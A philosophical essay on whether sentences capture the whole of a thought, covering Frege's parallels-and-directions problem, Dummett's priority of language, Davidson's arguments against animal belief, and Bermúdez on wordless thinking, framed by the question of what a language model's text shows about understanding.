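# Whether sentences can capture the whole of a thought, and what the text of a language model shows about its understanding

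## What the two theses say

Plato had Socrates describe thinking as a talk that the soul has with itself. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a collection on thought and language, Preston traces from there a tradition called "lingualism", whose members hold that people can in principle say whatever they can think. Other philosophers treat words as a late and imperfect addition to minds that already worked well without them. The disagreement matters in practice because people mostly judge one another's understanding from words. A teacher who reads a pupil's sound explanation of why the moon has phases concludes that the pupil understands. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, a great many people have drawn the same conclusion about a computer program because it wrote a sound explanation.

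That conclusion requires that the text has a meaning, that a thought produced the text, and that the content of that thought is what the text means. Any of these conditions can fail. Some paragraphs sound like explanations but have no meaning that anyone can identify. Scrabble tiles tipped onto a table might, very rarely, spell out a true sentence about the moon without any thought producing it. Many schoolchildren believe that the earth's shadow causes the moon's phases. If such a child writes "the phases depend on where the moon is relative to the sun", the child has written something true while thinking something false. Even if all three conditions hold, the teacher has evidence of only one thought, and understanding usually takes more than one. The child should also be able to work out, for example, whether people in Australia see a full moon on the same night.

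The Assumption of Parallelism is the claim that thoughts and sentences match, so that the right sentence gives the whole content of a thought. Without some such assumption, a reader could not infer the content of a thought from the meaning of a text. The name comes from Fleming's 1999 dissertation, *The linguistic u-turn in the philosophy of thought*. The Priority Thesis is the claim that philosophers have to explain thought through language, rather than the reverse. It bears on whether there was any thought behind a text. If the thesis is true, having a thought may amount to little more than using sentences competently, in which case a good text is strong evidence of thought. If it is false, a text is at best a sign of something separate, which may or may not be present.

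Nobody doubts that the pupil did some thinking, but whether a language model thinks is an open question, so it helps to know how the model produces its text. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large arithmetical function, whose adjustable numbers (the weights) engineers set by training it to predict the next piece of text. These pieces are called tokens, and each is a word or part of a word. Software turns every token of the user's question into a long list of numbers. The network passes these lists through a stack of layers, and each layer recomputes every list, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. From the last layer's numbers at the end of the text, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token, usually with an element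 of chance. It adds that token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. A page of explanation takes several hundred rounds. Most models in public use have had further training, on conversations and on problems with checkable answers, which changes the weights and therefore the probabilities, but not the procedure. This description doesn't settle whether any of the activations amount to a thought, but they are not text, and a user who reads the answer sees none of them.

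### A thought and the thinking of it

Philosophers in this debate use the word "thought" more narrowly than ordinary speakers do, following Gottlob Frege (1848–1925), the German mathematician who founded modern logic. Frege distinguished an episode of thinking, which happens at some time, from what the person thinks, which is true or false. He used "thought" (*Gedanke*) for the second of these, the content. On his view, as Preston reports it, an episode of thinking must belong to someone, while a thought can be shared by many people and can exist without a thinker. If a teacher and thirty pupils all think that the moon orbits the earth, there are thirty-one episodes of thinking and one thought.

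Frege held a strong version of this view. He placed thoughts in a "third realm", separate from physical objects and the contents of people's minds. Duke notes in *Dummett on the Origins of Analytical Philosophy* that, for Frege, a thought is true or false even if nobody has ever had it. Many philosophers have kept the distinction without accepting a third realm.

Frege also identified the thought with the *sense* of a declarative sentence. Sense, in his technical use, includes only what bears on truth, so "A and B" and "A but B" express the same thought, even though "but" adds a hint of contrast. "John loves Mary" and "Mary is loved by John" also express the same thought. However, replacing one name for an object with another can change the thought. The Morning Star and the Evening Star are both the planet Venus, but someone who has never learned this can believe that the Morning Star is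 a planet and doubt that the Evening Star is. Frege concluded that "The Morning Star is a planet" and "The Evening Star is a planet" express different thoughts because they present the same object in different ways.

The everyday inference conflates two questions, which thought a sentence expresses and whether anyone or anything is thinking that thought. A competent reader can often answer the first from the sentence and its setting alone. The sentence cannot settle the second, since a line in an encyclopedia expresses its thought even when nobody is thinking it.

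### What might match what

Fleming described the Assumption of Parallelism as the idea that the content of a thought runs parallel to the content of the linguistic expression that goes with it. That can mean at least three things, and philosophers who accept one need not accept the others.

The mildest is the *expressibility version*: for every thought there is some possible sentence that expresses it. The American philosopher John Searle defended this as the Principle of Expressibility, which Fraissler states as the claim that whatever can be thought can also be said. Ludwig Wittgenstein held something close to it in his *Tractatus* of 1921, where the thinkable and the sayable have the same limits. The sentence only has to be possible, so a person with no word for a certain shade of green, or for a certain kind of family quarrel, is no counterexample. Someone can always coin the word.

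According to the *exhaustion version*, the meaning of the sentence a person actually used leaves out nothing in the content of the thought. Jackman, in *Expression, Thought and Language*, states a similar principle, which he calls the expressive constraint. If a speaker sincerely utters "Baseball is popular in Boston" and thereby expresses a belief, then the belief and the utterance have the same content. This is a little stronger than exhaustion, because it also rules out a sentence that means more than the speaker had in mind. A similar idea is part of what Pollock (2004), in *The Structure of Thought*, loosely calls the Fregean theory of thought, in which the same proposition is both what a person believes and what the person's assertion conveys to others.

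The teacher needs exhaustion, or Jackman's constraint. Expressibility doesn't help, because although some sentence would surely have given the child's mistaken idea about the earth's shadow in full, the child wrote a different one. Jackman's constraint applies to a speaker who sincerely expresses a belief, so it assumes there is a belief to express. A reader can use it to tell what someone thinks, but not to show that a piece of text had a thinker.

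The *structure version* is the claim that the parts of the thought are arranged in the same way as the parts of the sentence. Frege held that the structure of a sentence can serve as a picture of the structure of the thought. When Bertrand Russell asked Wittgenstein in 1919 what the constituents of a thought were, Wittgenstein answered that he did not know, but that there had to be some and that they had to correspond to words.

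A correspondence between the parts of a sentence and the parts of a thought could mean that every meaningful part of the sentence contributes a part to the thought, or conversely that every part of the thought is expressed by some part of the sentence. Only the second claim guarantees that the sentence captures the whole thought, because the first allows the thought to contain more than the sentence expresses. Frege wrote that a part of the thought is the sense of part of the sentence, and the scholar Wolfgang Künne takes this to mean that every part of a thought is expressed. Bice (2023), in *The Decomposition of Thought*, finds the remark ambiguous and prefers the weaker reading, that the sentence's parts have counterparts in the thought. If Bice is right, a philosopher can accept the structure version and still allow that sentences leave things out.

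### First in what order?

The Priority Thesis is mainly the work of Michael Dummett (1925–2011), an Oxford philosopher and the most influential of Frege's commentators. Dummett thought that analytical philosophy began with a "linguistic turn". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)* quotes his definition, on which a philosopher takes this turn by recognising that the philosophical study of language can yield an account of thought, and that "a comprehensive account can only be so attained". Some have criticised this as history. Duke points out that G. E. Moore and Russell, whom everyone counts as founders of the tradition, do not fit the description, and that Frege fits it badly. But Dummett was also making a claim about thought, and its truth does not depend on the history.

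The claim's meaning depends on what "first" means. Davies (1996), in *Language and Thought*, separates three kinds of priority. In each, X is prior to Y if Y depends on X but X does not depend on Y.

Language might come first in the order of inquiry, meaning that we can find out about thoughts only by studying the sentences that express them. Davies calls this epistemological priority. Fleming describes a milder, methodological form, on which the best way to describe thoughts is as people put them into words. Neither form implies that language is more basic than thought, just as learning what stars contain by studying their light doesn't imply that the light is more basic than the stars.

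Language might instead come first in the order of explanation. On this reading, which matters most for Dummett, a philosopher explains what it is for a sentence to have a meaning without mentioning anyone's beliefs or intentions, and then explains what it is to have a thought in terms of the use of sentences. Davies observes that this explanation of meaning cannot rely on ordinary psychological notions, since they are to be explained later, and that hints of behaviourism in the result would be unsurprising. The British philosopher Paul Grice took the opposite route and analysed linguistic meaning through the beliefs and intentions of speakers. Davies reports that most people in the field think this has not worked either. Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, concluded that neither meaning nor thought explains the other and that philosophers have to explain the two together.

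On the strongest reading, there can be no thought without language. Davidson agreed, arguing that to have beliefs, a creature must belong to a community of speakers and interpret what the others say. Strictly, he did not give language priority, since he thought that language also depends on thought. Davies distinguishes the claim that thought requires language from the question of explanation. A philosopher may accept that claim and still deny that an account of language will yield an account of thought.

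People who argue about machines tend to switch between these readings, but only the explanatory one would give much support to the inference from text to understanding. If language comes first only in the order of inquiry, then text is good evidence of what a thing thinks, provided it thinks at all, but that leaves open whether it does. If language is a condition of thought, then a thing without language has no thoughts, but a thing with language may have none either, just as a room can contain oxygen without being on fire. On the explanatory reading, thought is explained through language. Dummett took from the later Wittgenstein the idea that to understand a word is to be able to use it correctly. If both claims are right, it would be hard to deny understanding to a program that used words correctly in every context. The dispute would then be about how much "correctly" covers, and whether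 use must include dealings with the things the words are about.

Fleming himself wanted a partial retreat, which he called the Linguistic U-Turn. His test case was thinking about a particular object. He argued that philosophers can't extend an explanation of how a name refers to a thing to cover how a mind thinks of it, though many had assumed they could. In particular, he argued that what a name refers to doesn't explain what the corresponding thought represents.

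### Why the two theses come apart

Fleming remarks that most philosophers who accept the Priority Thesis take it as a sign of a deeper truth, Parallelism. The two theses fit well together, because if every thought had a sentence that matched it perfectly, studying sentences would be a very good way to study thoughts. But neither thesis entails the other, which is easiest to see by looking at which philosophers hold each one.

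Dummett holds both theses. He thinks that language can express every thought, and he needs to think so, because an account that explains thought through sentences could not cover a thought that no sentence can express. Searle agrees that language can express every thought, but he puts thought first, holding that sentences get their meaning from the minds of the people who use them. Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of psychology, also puts thought first, but he denies that sentences capture the whole of a thought, since he thinks that the sentences people utter routinely fail to spell out what they have in mind.

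Fodor disagrees with Parallelism less than this suggests. His best-known hypothesis, as Preston summarises it, is that thinking literally consists of computations on sentences in "mentalese", an inner language that people are born with. To believe something is to have a mentalese sentence with that meaning stored in the right place. So Fodor does think that thoughts have the structure of sentences, though not English sentences. *Three Views of Language* lists this kind of view, on which beliefs come before public language and get their content from a private one, among the positions that have had wide support in recent analytic philosophy.

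The remaining combination is that language comes first and Parallelism is false. Frege is the obvious candidate for holding it, provided that "first" means first in the order of inquiry. According to a review of Dummett's *The Nature and Future of Philosophy* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Frege regarded language as the only mirror of thought that people have, and as a distorting one. The reviewer adds that Frege gave thought priority over language, which is why he built the concept-script, an artificial notation that departs from ordinary grammar to mirror thought more faithfully. Someone with this view has to study thought through language, without trusting language to represent it accurately.

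### Parallel lines and their directions

Frege's claim that sentences picture thoughts fits poorly with his distrust of ordinary grammar, but he had good reasons for it. In one of his last essays, he marvelled that people can express a vast number of thoughts with a few syllables, including thoughts nobody has had before, and that hearers can understand thoughts that are new to them too. He explained this by saying that thoughts have parts, that these correspond to parts of sentences, and that a hearer who knows the parts can put together the whole.

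A second reason to think that the senses of words are parts of a thought comes from Frege's Morning Star example, which Heck and May reconstruct in *The Composition of Thoughts*. If we replace "the Morning Star" with "the Evening Star" in "The Morning Star is a planet", the new sentence expresses a different thought. Frege explained this by saying that the two names have different senses. But if the senses of the words merely *determine* the thought, as inputs determine the result of a calculation, his explanation is not enough, because different inputs can give the same result. For example, "Venus is a planet" and "Mars is a planet" contain names of different things but have the same truth-value. Two different senses might likewise determine the same thought, so Frege would have shown only that the two thoughts *could* differ. If the senses are *parts* of the thought, however, replacing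 one with a different one gives a different thought, and Frege's explanation works.

So Frege needed structured thoughts. The trouble is that he also said things that seem to rule out a neat match with sentences, and the most discussed of them is about geometry. In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884) he considered these two sentences:

- Line *a* is parallel to line *b*.
- The direction of *a* is the direction of *b*.

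The two sentences differ in grammar. One names two lines and relates them as parallel, while the other is an identity statement, like "Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens", about the lines' directions. But Frege held that they share a content. He said that moving from the first to the second carves up this content in a new way and so yields a new concept, that of a direction. He wanted to do the same for numbers. A waiter can check that "there are just as many forks as knives" by laying them out in pairs, without counting. Carving up that content differently gives "the number of forks is the number of knives", which refers to numbers.

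In *Frege*, Penco describes a conflict between two of Frege's claims. The first is that sentences with different structures can express the same thought. The second is that a sentence's structure reflects the structure of the thought it expresses. If each thought has only one structure, two sentences with different structures can't both reflect it.

Dummett's solution was to say that only a logically perfect notation mirrors thought. Ordinary sentences come in many forms, but translating them into Frege's concept-script removes the differences. For example, "There is at least one square root of 4", "The concept *square root of 4* is realised" and "4 has the property of being the square of something" have three different grammatical structures in English, but in logical notation they all become a single formula, meaning that there is an *x* whose square is 4. The structure version then applies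 to the formula, but not necessarily to English sentences.

Penco grants that this is basically right but objects that it makes a substantive claim about thought and language true by definition. If a critic produces a sentence whose structure differs from that of the thought, the defender can answer that the sentence does not give the thought in its most fundamental form. Since "most fundamental form" just means the form that matches, no sentence could ever count against the match. It is also unclear how anyone would find out which form is the fundamental one, except by deciding in advance that standard logical notation has it.

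Translating sentences into logical symbols does not remove the problem. Frege took "if A then B" and "not both A and not-B" to express the same thought, and likewise "A and B" and "B and A", but the sentences in each pair differ in structure even in symbols. So do the two sentences in the directions example. A logician would write one with a sign for parallelism, *a* ∥ *b*, and the other with an equals sign and a function, dir(*a*) = dir(*b*).

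Dummett concluded that Frege was mistaken about that pair. He relied on the principle, as Bermúdez gives it in *Frege on Thoughts and Their Structure*, that two sentences cannot express the same thought if one involves a concept that the other does not. Only one sentence in the pair contains the word "direction". David Bell, Dummett's main opponent in the dispute, objected that this begs the question by treating the words in a sentence as a guide to the concepts in the thought. Bermúdez has a reply that doesn't depend on the words. One can imagine a creature that is good at telling parallel lines from others but has no notion of a direction as something lines have in common. It would understand the sentence about parallels but not the one about directions. He suggests that small children learning to count are in much the same position with pairing and number.

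Heck and May also conclude that the two sentences cannot express one thought. Having different parts is not enough to show this, since a single chair consists of a seat, a back and some legs, and also of molecules. "Parallel" and "same direction" might likewise be different groupings of the same smaller parts, but they think this could work only if "parallel" *meant* "having the same direction", so that it already included the notion of direction. Frege himself ruled this out. He thought that people get their geometrical notions from intuition, that they can intuit parallel lines, and that the idea of direction is derived. Claiming only that the sentences agree in truth-value would not help, since "*a* is parallel to *a*" also agrees in truth-value with "Snow is white". The argument is hard to answer on Frege's own terms. But when he wrote about carving up content in 1884, he had not yet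 distinguished sense from reference, and his older notion of content was loose enough for the two sentences to have the same content.

Others have tried to save both of Frege's claims by revising the account of what a thought is. Bell ended up denying that thoughts have any fixed inner structure. Penco rejects this on the ground that what a person grasps in grasping a thought is already structured. He argues instead that Frege used the word "thought" in two senses. Sometimes it means a condition under which a sentence is true, and sometimes it means something finer that reflects how the matter looks to the person who has the thought. Suppose a beginner in a logic course believes that if it rains, the match is off. In one sense she also believes that it is not the case both that it rains and that the match is not off, because the truth-conditions are the same. But she may well hesitate if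 someone puts it to her in those words.

Bice thinks there was never a contradiction. Frege wrote that "one and the same thought can be split up in different ways", and he thought of wholes in general like that. A regiment divides into battalions, companies or soldiers, and no division is the real one. The thought that John loves Mary divides into John and what one says of him, or equally into Mary and what one says of her. This accounts for active and passive sentences very well. It is more doubtful whether it accounts for parallels and directions because, as Heck and May argue, regrouping the parts of a thought will not produce a concept that was not among them. It also weakens the structure version a good deal. On Bice's reading, a sentence shows one way of dividing a thought, and a reader cannot tell from its grammar that the writer divided the thought that way.

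Heck and May insist that the question of how a thought is put together is about how sentences get their truth-conditions, and no more about the psychology of thinking than about the metaphysics of thoughts. The structure belongs to the thought's content. Settling the dispute, for example by proving that "The Morning Star is a planet" expresses a thought with exactly two parts, would therefore leave open what goes on in an astronomer who thinks it, including whether anything in her is divided in two.

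## A dog under a tree and a driver in traffic: thinking without words

In the early 1970s the American philosopher Norman Malcolm, who had studied with Wittgenstein, told a story about a dog chasing a neighbour's cat. The cat runs at full speed towards an oak, then swerves and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't see the cat swerve. It rears up against the oak, paws at the trunk and barks into the branches. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

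The example is stronger because the dog is wrong. The oak is empty, so the ordinary explanation of the barking is that the dog falsely believes the cat is there. If the cat were in the oak, one could perhaps say that the dog had simply followed it. If the ordinary explanation is right, a creature without language has a belief, and the strongest reading of the Priority Thesis, on which there is no thought without language, is false. Malcolm himself was cautious. He would say that the dog thinks the cat is up the tree, but not that it "has the thought that" the cat is up the tree, which he thought implied framing a proposition.

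Donald Davidson denied that the dog had even the belief. In a note to his 1982 paper "Rational Animals", he recalls lecturing under the title "Why Animals Can't Think" about ten times, in places from Valdosta, Georgia, to Auckland.

### Which belief?

Suppose the oak is the oldest tree in sight and the one the cat climbed the last time the dog chased it. Davidson asked whether the dog thinks that the cat went up the oak, up the oldest tree, or up the same tree as last time. Someone could accept one of these and doubt the others, so by Frege's test they are different thoughts. We could ask a person which she had in mind, but nothing the dog does at the foot of the tree favours one over another. According to the lecture notes *Donald Davidson*, Wittgenstein had similarly remarked that we can say a dog expects its master to beat it, but not that it expects its master to beat it tomorrow.

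Davidson thought it did not help much to say only that the dog believes *of* that tree that the cat went up it, leaving open how the dog conceives of the tree. A blog summary, Notes from the Wired's *Rational Animals by Donald Davidson* (2025), explains his reply that the dog would still need some way of picking out the tree. To pick it out *as* a tree, the dog needs some general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, and can burn. No single belief of this kind is required, but a creature with none of them has no beliefs about trees.

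Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), objects that the reasoning is fallacious. Beliefs and sentences both have definite content, but it follows that belief requires language only if nothing except language has definite content, which Davidson never shows. She also doubts that all human beliefs are so definite. Davidson did not rest his case on this point, however. In his earlier paper "Thought and Talk", he claimed only that, without speech, the evidence would not justify the fine distinctions we usually make.

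Watching the dog on several occasions can help us distinguish between beliefs that would all fit a single bout of barking. For example, if the cat climbed a beech on Monday and the dog loses sight of the cat on Tuesday, we can see whether the dog heads for the beech. The dog probably doesn't think of any tree as the oldest, since there is no sign that dogs have any idea how old trees are.

In *Thoughtful Brutes*, Bennett (1988) disagrees with the American philosopher W. V. Quine about what counts as good evidence here. Quine held that when we say what an animal thinks, we are using a "dramatic idiom", putting ourselves in the animal's place and speaking for it. Bennett thinks we can do better than that, but he demands strong evidence. He describes experiments on young roosters by Peter Marler's team at Rockefeller University. A rooster that saw what looked like a predator was most likely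 to give an alarm call if there was a female of its own species in the next cage. It was less likely to call if the neighbour was a male, and almost never called if the cage was empty or held some other kind of bird. This looks like an intention to warn, but Bennett learned from Marler that the rooster could see its neighbour at the time, so a fixed response to the two sights together would have had the same result. Bennett wanted to know what the rooster would do with only indirect evidence of a neighbour, and whether experience would change what it treated as evidence. For Malcolm's dog, the equivalent test might be whether it would go over to the maple if it heard a mew from there.

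### The argument from error

Davidson's main argument does not depend on how finely we can describe a dog's beliefs. It concerns *propositional attitudes*, states such as believing, wanting or fearing that something is so. Roskies reconstructs it in three premises:

1. A creature with any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature with beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature with the concept of belief has language.

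So a creature without language has no propositional attitudes. Davidson uses "language" to mean the ability to speak and understand others' speech, so an inner code like Fodor's mentalese would not be enough.

Few people dispute the first premise. A dog that runs to an oak because it wants to catch a cat must take the cat to be somewhere.

For the second, Davidson used the example of surprise. A woman who believes she has a coin in her pocket is surprised to find the pocket empty. If she had no view on the matter, the empty pocket would not surprise her. Davidson argued that to be surprised, she must notice a contrast between what she believed and what is true, and that this takes a belief about a belief. Having the concept of belief means understanding that a belief can be mistaken, and Davidson thought that every believer must understand this. That is a large step, because even if surprise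 does require the concept of error, he would still have to show that nothing can have a belief without being capable of surprise.

The third premise rests on what Davidson called triangulation. If a creature on its own responds to something differently on different days, nothing marks any of the responses as an error. If two creatures respond to the same object and to each other, each can compare its response with the other's. When they talk, they can disagree about the object, and so they come to think of it as being a certain way whatever either of them believes. Notes from the Wired reports that Davidson admitted he had no direct argument that language was the *only* way to get this idea. "Thought and Talk" does not supply one. It shows at most that interpreting other people's speech requires the concept of a false belief, since speakers make mistakes. The third premise is the converse,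 that having the concept requires interpreting speech.

Roskies adds two objections. First, the story of the two creatures doesn't seem to require speech, since they could just as well be hunting or playing together. Second, a creature can triangulate with a companion only if it already takes the companion to be part of a world outside itself, so it cannot get the idea of such a world from triangulation.

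Roskies's main criticism is that "the concept of belief" can mean several things, and no single meaning makes both the second and third premises true. On a demanding meaning, a creature has the concept if it can pass a false-belief test. In the classic version, a child watches a character put chocolate in a cupboard and leave. Someone then moves the chocolate, and the experimenter asks the child where the character will look for it. Most psychologists have held that children fail until they are about four. But two- and three-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is very hard to deny that they have beliefs. In that case, premise 2 is false. Some researchers claim that fifteen-month-old infants pass a version of the test that involves no talking. If they are right, premise 3 is false instead. The infant results remain contested, but Roskies's point does not depend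 on them, because one of the two premises is false either way.

In an undemanding sense, having the concept of belief only means grasping that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Roskies applies Davidson's own test for the concept, which is surprise. In a 1992 experiment, Karen Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy, hid it behind a screen, and then added a second toy behind the screen. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Roskies takes them to be surprised, more than a year before they could talk. Monkeys also look longer at outcomes that violate expectation. So if surprise shows that a creature has the concept of belief, premise 3 is false.

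Davidson might have warned against putting too much weight on infants' looking times, with some justification. An infant's visual system could register a mismatch between prediction and outcome without the infant having any view about her own earlier state. But if Davidson means more by surprise than registering such a mismatch, it is less clear why every believer should be capable of it.

A third meaning, between these two, concerns attributing mental states to others. Roskies cites work by Hare and colleagues, who found that low-ranking chimpanzees went for food that a dominant animal could not see and left alone food that it could. This suggests that they keep track of what others see. In 2015, Roskies found no compelling evidence that animals attribute *beliefs* to one another, and she allows that doing so might require language. But Davidson gave no reason to think that a creature must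 be able to attribute beliefs in order to have them. Roskies concludes that his argument sounds convincing because readers take the concept of belief to be simple in premise 2 and sophisticated in premise 3. Read that way, both premises may be true, but the conclusion does not follow from them.

Even if the argument had worked, it would not have established the Priority Thesis in Dummett's sense. The abstract of Davidson's *Thought and talk* (1975) begins by calling it evident that speaking depends on thinking. Someone who says "The candle is out" must intend to utter words that are true only if a certain candle is out, and must believe that these words will do it. Davidson held that an interpreter must work out what speakers mean and what they believe at the same time, and that thought and talk emerge together. *Language and Thought*, a chapter in a 2013 companion to Davidson's work (not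 Davies's essay of the same name), contains an objection even to this view, on the grounds that people interpret non-linguistic utterances before linguistic ones.

### Dummett's reasons, and his driver

Dummett gave priority to language. His "fundamental axiom" of analytical philosophy, which Duke quotes in *Dummett on the Origins of Analytical Philosophy*, is that the only way to analyse thought is to analyse language.

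One of his reasons was that many people can share a thought, so it can't be private to one mind, as a headache is. Frege placed thoughts in a third realm, so he had to explain how a human mind grasps them. Dummett regarded that realm as mythology. A language also exists outside any one person's mind, but it is a public institution that children learn from other people. If thoughts are what sentences express, many people can share one without a third realm.

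He also thought that philosophers had no account of grasping a thought except as understanding a sentence that expresses it. If language is a code for thoughts that speakers already have, somebody must explain what it is to have a thought that isn't in words. Understanding a sentence seemed easier to explain, because people show this ability in how they use words.

Neither reason is conclusive. Two dogs under the same oak may both take the cat to be up it, and if they have beliefs at all, nothing seems to stop them from sharing this one. The fact that thoughts can be shared counts against treating them as private images, but it doesn't show that they depend on sentences. Butterfill (2004) attacks the second reason in *Review of Thinking without Words by Jose Luis Bermudez*. Butterfill is willing to concede that grasping a thought is understanding a sentence, but replies that we then need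 to know what understanding a sentence is. Nobody has got any further with that than with grasping thoughts, "probably because understanding a sentence involves grasping the thought it expresses". Dummett would have appealed to the use of words, but under the restriction that Davies described, he could not have mentioned what speakers believe or intend.

Dummett raised a hard case for his own view. A driver or a canoeist may have to judge quickly how fast other cars or boats are approaching, where their paths will cross and how to keep clear. We would naturally call this concentrated thinking, but the driver does not do it in words. Dummett thought that it did not even have the structure of a sentence, and suggested that the driver imagines movements laid over the scene in front of her. But what she imagines can be wrong, as a belief can, so he called these states *proto-thoughts*.

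In his prologue to *Orígenes de la filosofía analítica* (2020), the Spanish edition of Dummett's book, Gianluigi Oliveri imagines the driver arguing heatedly with her passengers about Brexit. She stops at a red light without losing the thread of the argument. Oliveri says she is using language for the argument, so whatever she thinks about the light, she does not think it in language. Ariel Dottori, the book's translator, asks how she could stop at a red light without the concept of red and without having learned the rules of the road. He adds that he has never seen a dog obey a traffic signal. He seems right about traffic lights, but his objection shows only that the driver once learned a rule, not that she now goes through it in a sentence. Braking for a van that swerves into her lane doesn't require a rule, and street dogs avoid vans too.

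For Dummett, proto-thoughts differ from full thoughts in being tied to what the creature is doing at the time. A man on his way to work may suddenly realize that he has left an important document at home and turn back for it. Dummett says that an animal or an infant cannot act like that. He had in mind the chimpanzees that the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler studied during the First World War, some of which stacked boxes to reach a banana. Dummett allowed that they solved the problem by something like thinking, but only as part of trying to get the banana.

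Desert ants make this line harder to draw. The philosopher Carruthers describes how a Tunisian ant wanders up to a hundred metres from its nest, zigzagging over ground it has never crossed before. When it finds food, it runs straight home and arrives within centimetres of the nest. It must combine the distance and direction of every leg of its journey, using the sun as a compass. On its next trip it goes directly to the same food. Each outing is different, so a fixed routine or a habit built up by rewards can't explain this. The ant is foraging throughout, so Dummett could still count its states as proto-thoughts. But it is using information from an earlier trip about a place it can't see. The man who turns back for his document is also in the middle of something, since he needs it for work. He differs from the ant in how many kinds of thing can come to mind and when, which looks like a difference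 of degree.

The concession also narrows the Priority Thesis to full thoughts. Proto-thoughts need an explanation that does not rely on sentences, and any such explanation raises the question of how far it extends.

### Thinking of an object before naming it

Gareth Evans, an Oxford philosopher, had already tried to explain a central kind of full thought without starting from language. In *The Varieties of Reference*, which John McDowell edited and which was published in 1982, two years after Evans died, he argued that to think about one particular thing, a thinker must know which thing it is. She may be able to see it, keep track of it and tell where it is in relation to her own body, she may be able to recognise it when she meets it again, or she may know some fact that is true of nothing else. A child who watches a ball roll under a chair can satisfy the first of these conditions whether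 or not she has a word for the ball. Evans then used this account to explain how people understand names and words like "this", which reverses Dummett's order and fits what Fleming concluded about names and thoughts of objects.

Dummett accepted that, by his definition, Evans no longer counted as an analytical philosopher. Most readers would rather give up the definition. Evans's book also counts against Dummett's claim that this kind of account is impossible, because it explains thinking about objects without using sentences.

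Evans, however, set a requirement for thought that dogs may not meet, which he called the Generality Constraint. A thinker must be able to combine her idea of the cat with every property she can think of. If she can think that the cat is in the tree, and also has the idea of being asleep, she must be able to think that the cat is asleep. A dog that can represent the cat only as something to chase does not meet the constraint. Evans accepted that animals share our more basic ways of taking in information through the senses. He thought this information could be richer than a thinker's concepts, as when someone sees more shades of colour than she has concepts for. But he kept the words "thought" and "judgement" for something more demanding. So although he denied that we must explain language before we can explain thought, he did not claim that creatures without language have full thoughts.

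### Bermúdez and the limits of wordless thought

In *Thinking without Words* (2003), Bermúdez argued that some animals and infants really think, meaning that they have structured representations and reason about what their actions will bring about. To say what they think, he used theories that philosophers had tried on human thought and found too crude. One is *success semantics*, which holds that the content of a belief is the condition that must hold for actions based on it to satisfy the creature's desires. Suppose the dog wants the cat and goes to the oak. This will get it the cat only if the cat is in the oak, so on this theory the dog believes that the cat is in the oak.

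Success semantics gives a fairly good answer to Davidson. The condition for the belief's truth is the same whether we call the tree the oak or the oldest tree in sight, so we do not have to choose between the descriptions. The dog's belief can be true or false even though nothing in it corresponds to the difference between them. It would be a thought in the first of Penco's two senses, a condition for truth, but not in the second, finer sense.

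Desires are harder to account for. Bermúdez said that a desire is for whatever state of affairs would end the resulting behaviour, so hunger is a desire for food because being fed stops the foraging. Fodor, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books in 2003, pointed out that an animal may keep foraging after it has eaten, in order to hoard. He added that someone who wants salted peanuts usually keeps reaching for more after eating some, even though salted peanuts were what she wanted.

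Bermúdez built his account around what evidence would show that a creature has a particular thought. Fodor thought this whole approach was mistaken. The Big Bang theory did not include instructions for testing it, he said, and a theory of what animals think need not include them either. He preferred to suppose that animals, like us, think in a mental language, and to leave it to experimenters to find out whether they do. This is a fair point about theories in general, but Davidson's question was which belief the dog has. We cannot answer that just by supposing that the dog has a sentence in its head, because we would still need to know which sentence it is.

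Carruthers, who also reviewed the book, found it too cautious. Bermúdez counted a choice as a real decision only if the animal chose between actions by representing their consequences. Carruthers replied that people often don't do this. When he is thirsty and remembers that there is cold beer in the fridge, he walks to the fridge without having to think that walking there will cause him to have a beer. He sees no reason to deny that a bird also makes a decision when it uses its mental map of the area to choose the nearer of two food stores.

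Although Bermúdez defended wordless thinking, he also argued that some thoughts are impossible without language. He claimed that creatures without it cannot think *about* thoughts, and so cannot think many other thoughts, including those that involve "not" or "every". His argument, as Butterfill sets it out, has two premises. A creature can think a thought containing "not" only if it can think about how the truth of one thought bears on the truth of another, which Bermúdez called *intentional ascent*. And it can think about thoughts only if it can think about sentences, which is *semantic ascent*. In his view, animals have only a "proto-negation" that applies to a property and not to a whole thought. A hunting animal might represent the prey as absent without being able to deny the thought "the prey is here".

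Butterfill doubts both premises. Someone who thinks that the cat is not here is thinking about a cat, and apparently not about the truth of a thought. If she doesn't use the ability to think about truth to think this, it is unclear why she needs it. Bermúdez argued for the second premise by elimination. To think about a thought consciously, we need it in a form we can hold in mind, and he rejected every candidate except sentences of a public language. But he also wrote that "we have little idea of what the vehicle of nonlinguistic thought might be", so it is hard to see how he could have ruled that vehicle out.

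Carruthers grants that one kind of conscious reflection on one's own thoughts may require language, but he says it doesn't follow that all thinking about thoughts does. He mentions evidence from people whose language is severely damaged. Fodor argues that to learn English, a child has to learn that people say "it's raining" to communicate the thought that it is raining. If she can't think about thoughts until she has a language, it is a mystery how she ever learns one.

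More recently, Bermúdez has developed the claim in terms of inner speech, or silently talking to oneself. On his view, we can examine our own thoughts only by putting them into words that reveal their *canonical structure*, roughly the logical arrangement of their parts. This assumes a form of the structure version of Parallelism, and Bernués and Jorba (2025) attack that assumption in *Bermúdez’s view on inner speech*.

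According to Simpson and Valente (2026), in *The philosophy of José Luis Bermúdez*, the attack begins from the fact that ordinary sentences often do not settle exactly what they mean. If I say one to myself, something has to fix which thought I am examining. Bermúdez answers that unconscious processing fixes it. But then the thought is already definite before I put it into words, and a full sentence in the head seems to add nothing that a fragment would not. If instead the words have to fix the thought, only something like a logical formula would be explicit enough, and people don't talk to themselves in formulas. Bernués and Jorba also cite studies of children between four and six who can reflect on thoughts before their inner speech has developed. Bermúdez replied that the children may have only a more primitive relative of the ability. He took the dilemma more seriously and revised parts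 of his view to meet it.

### How much priority is left

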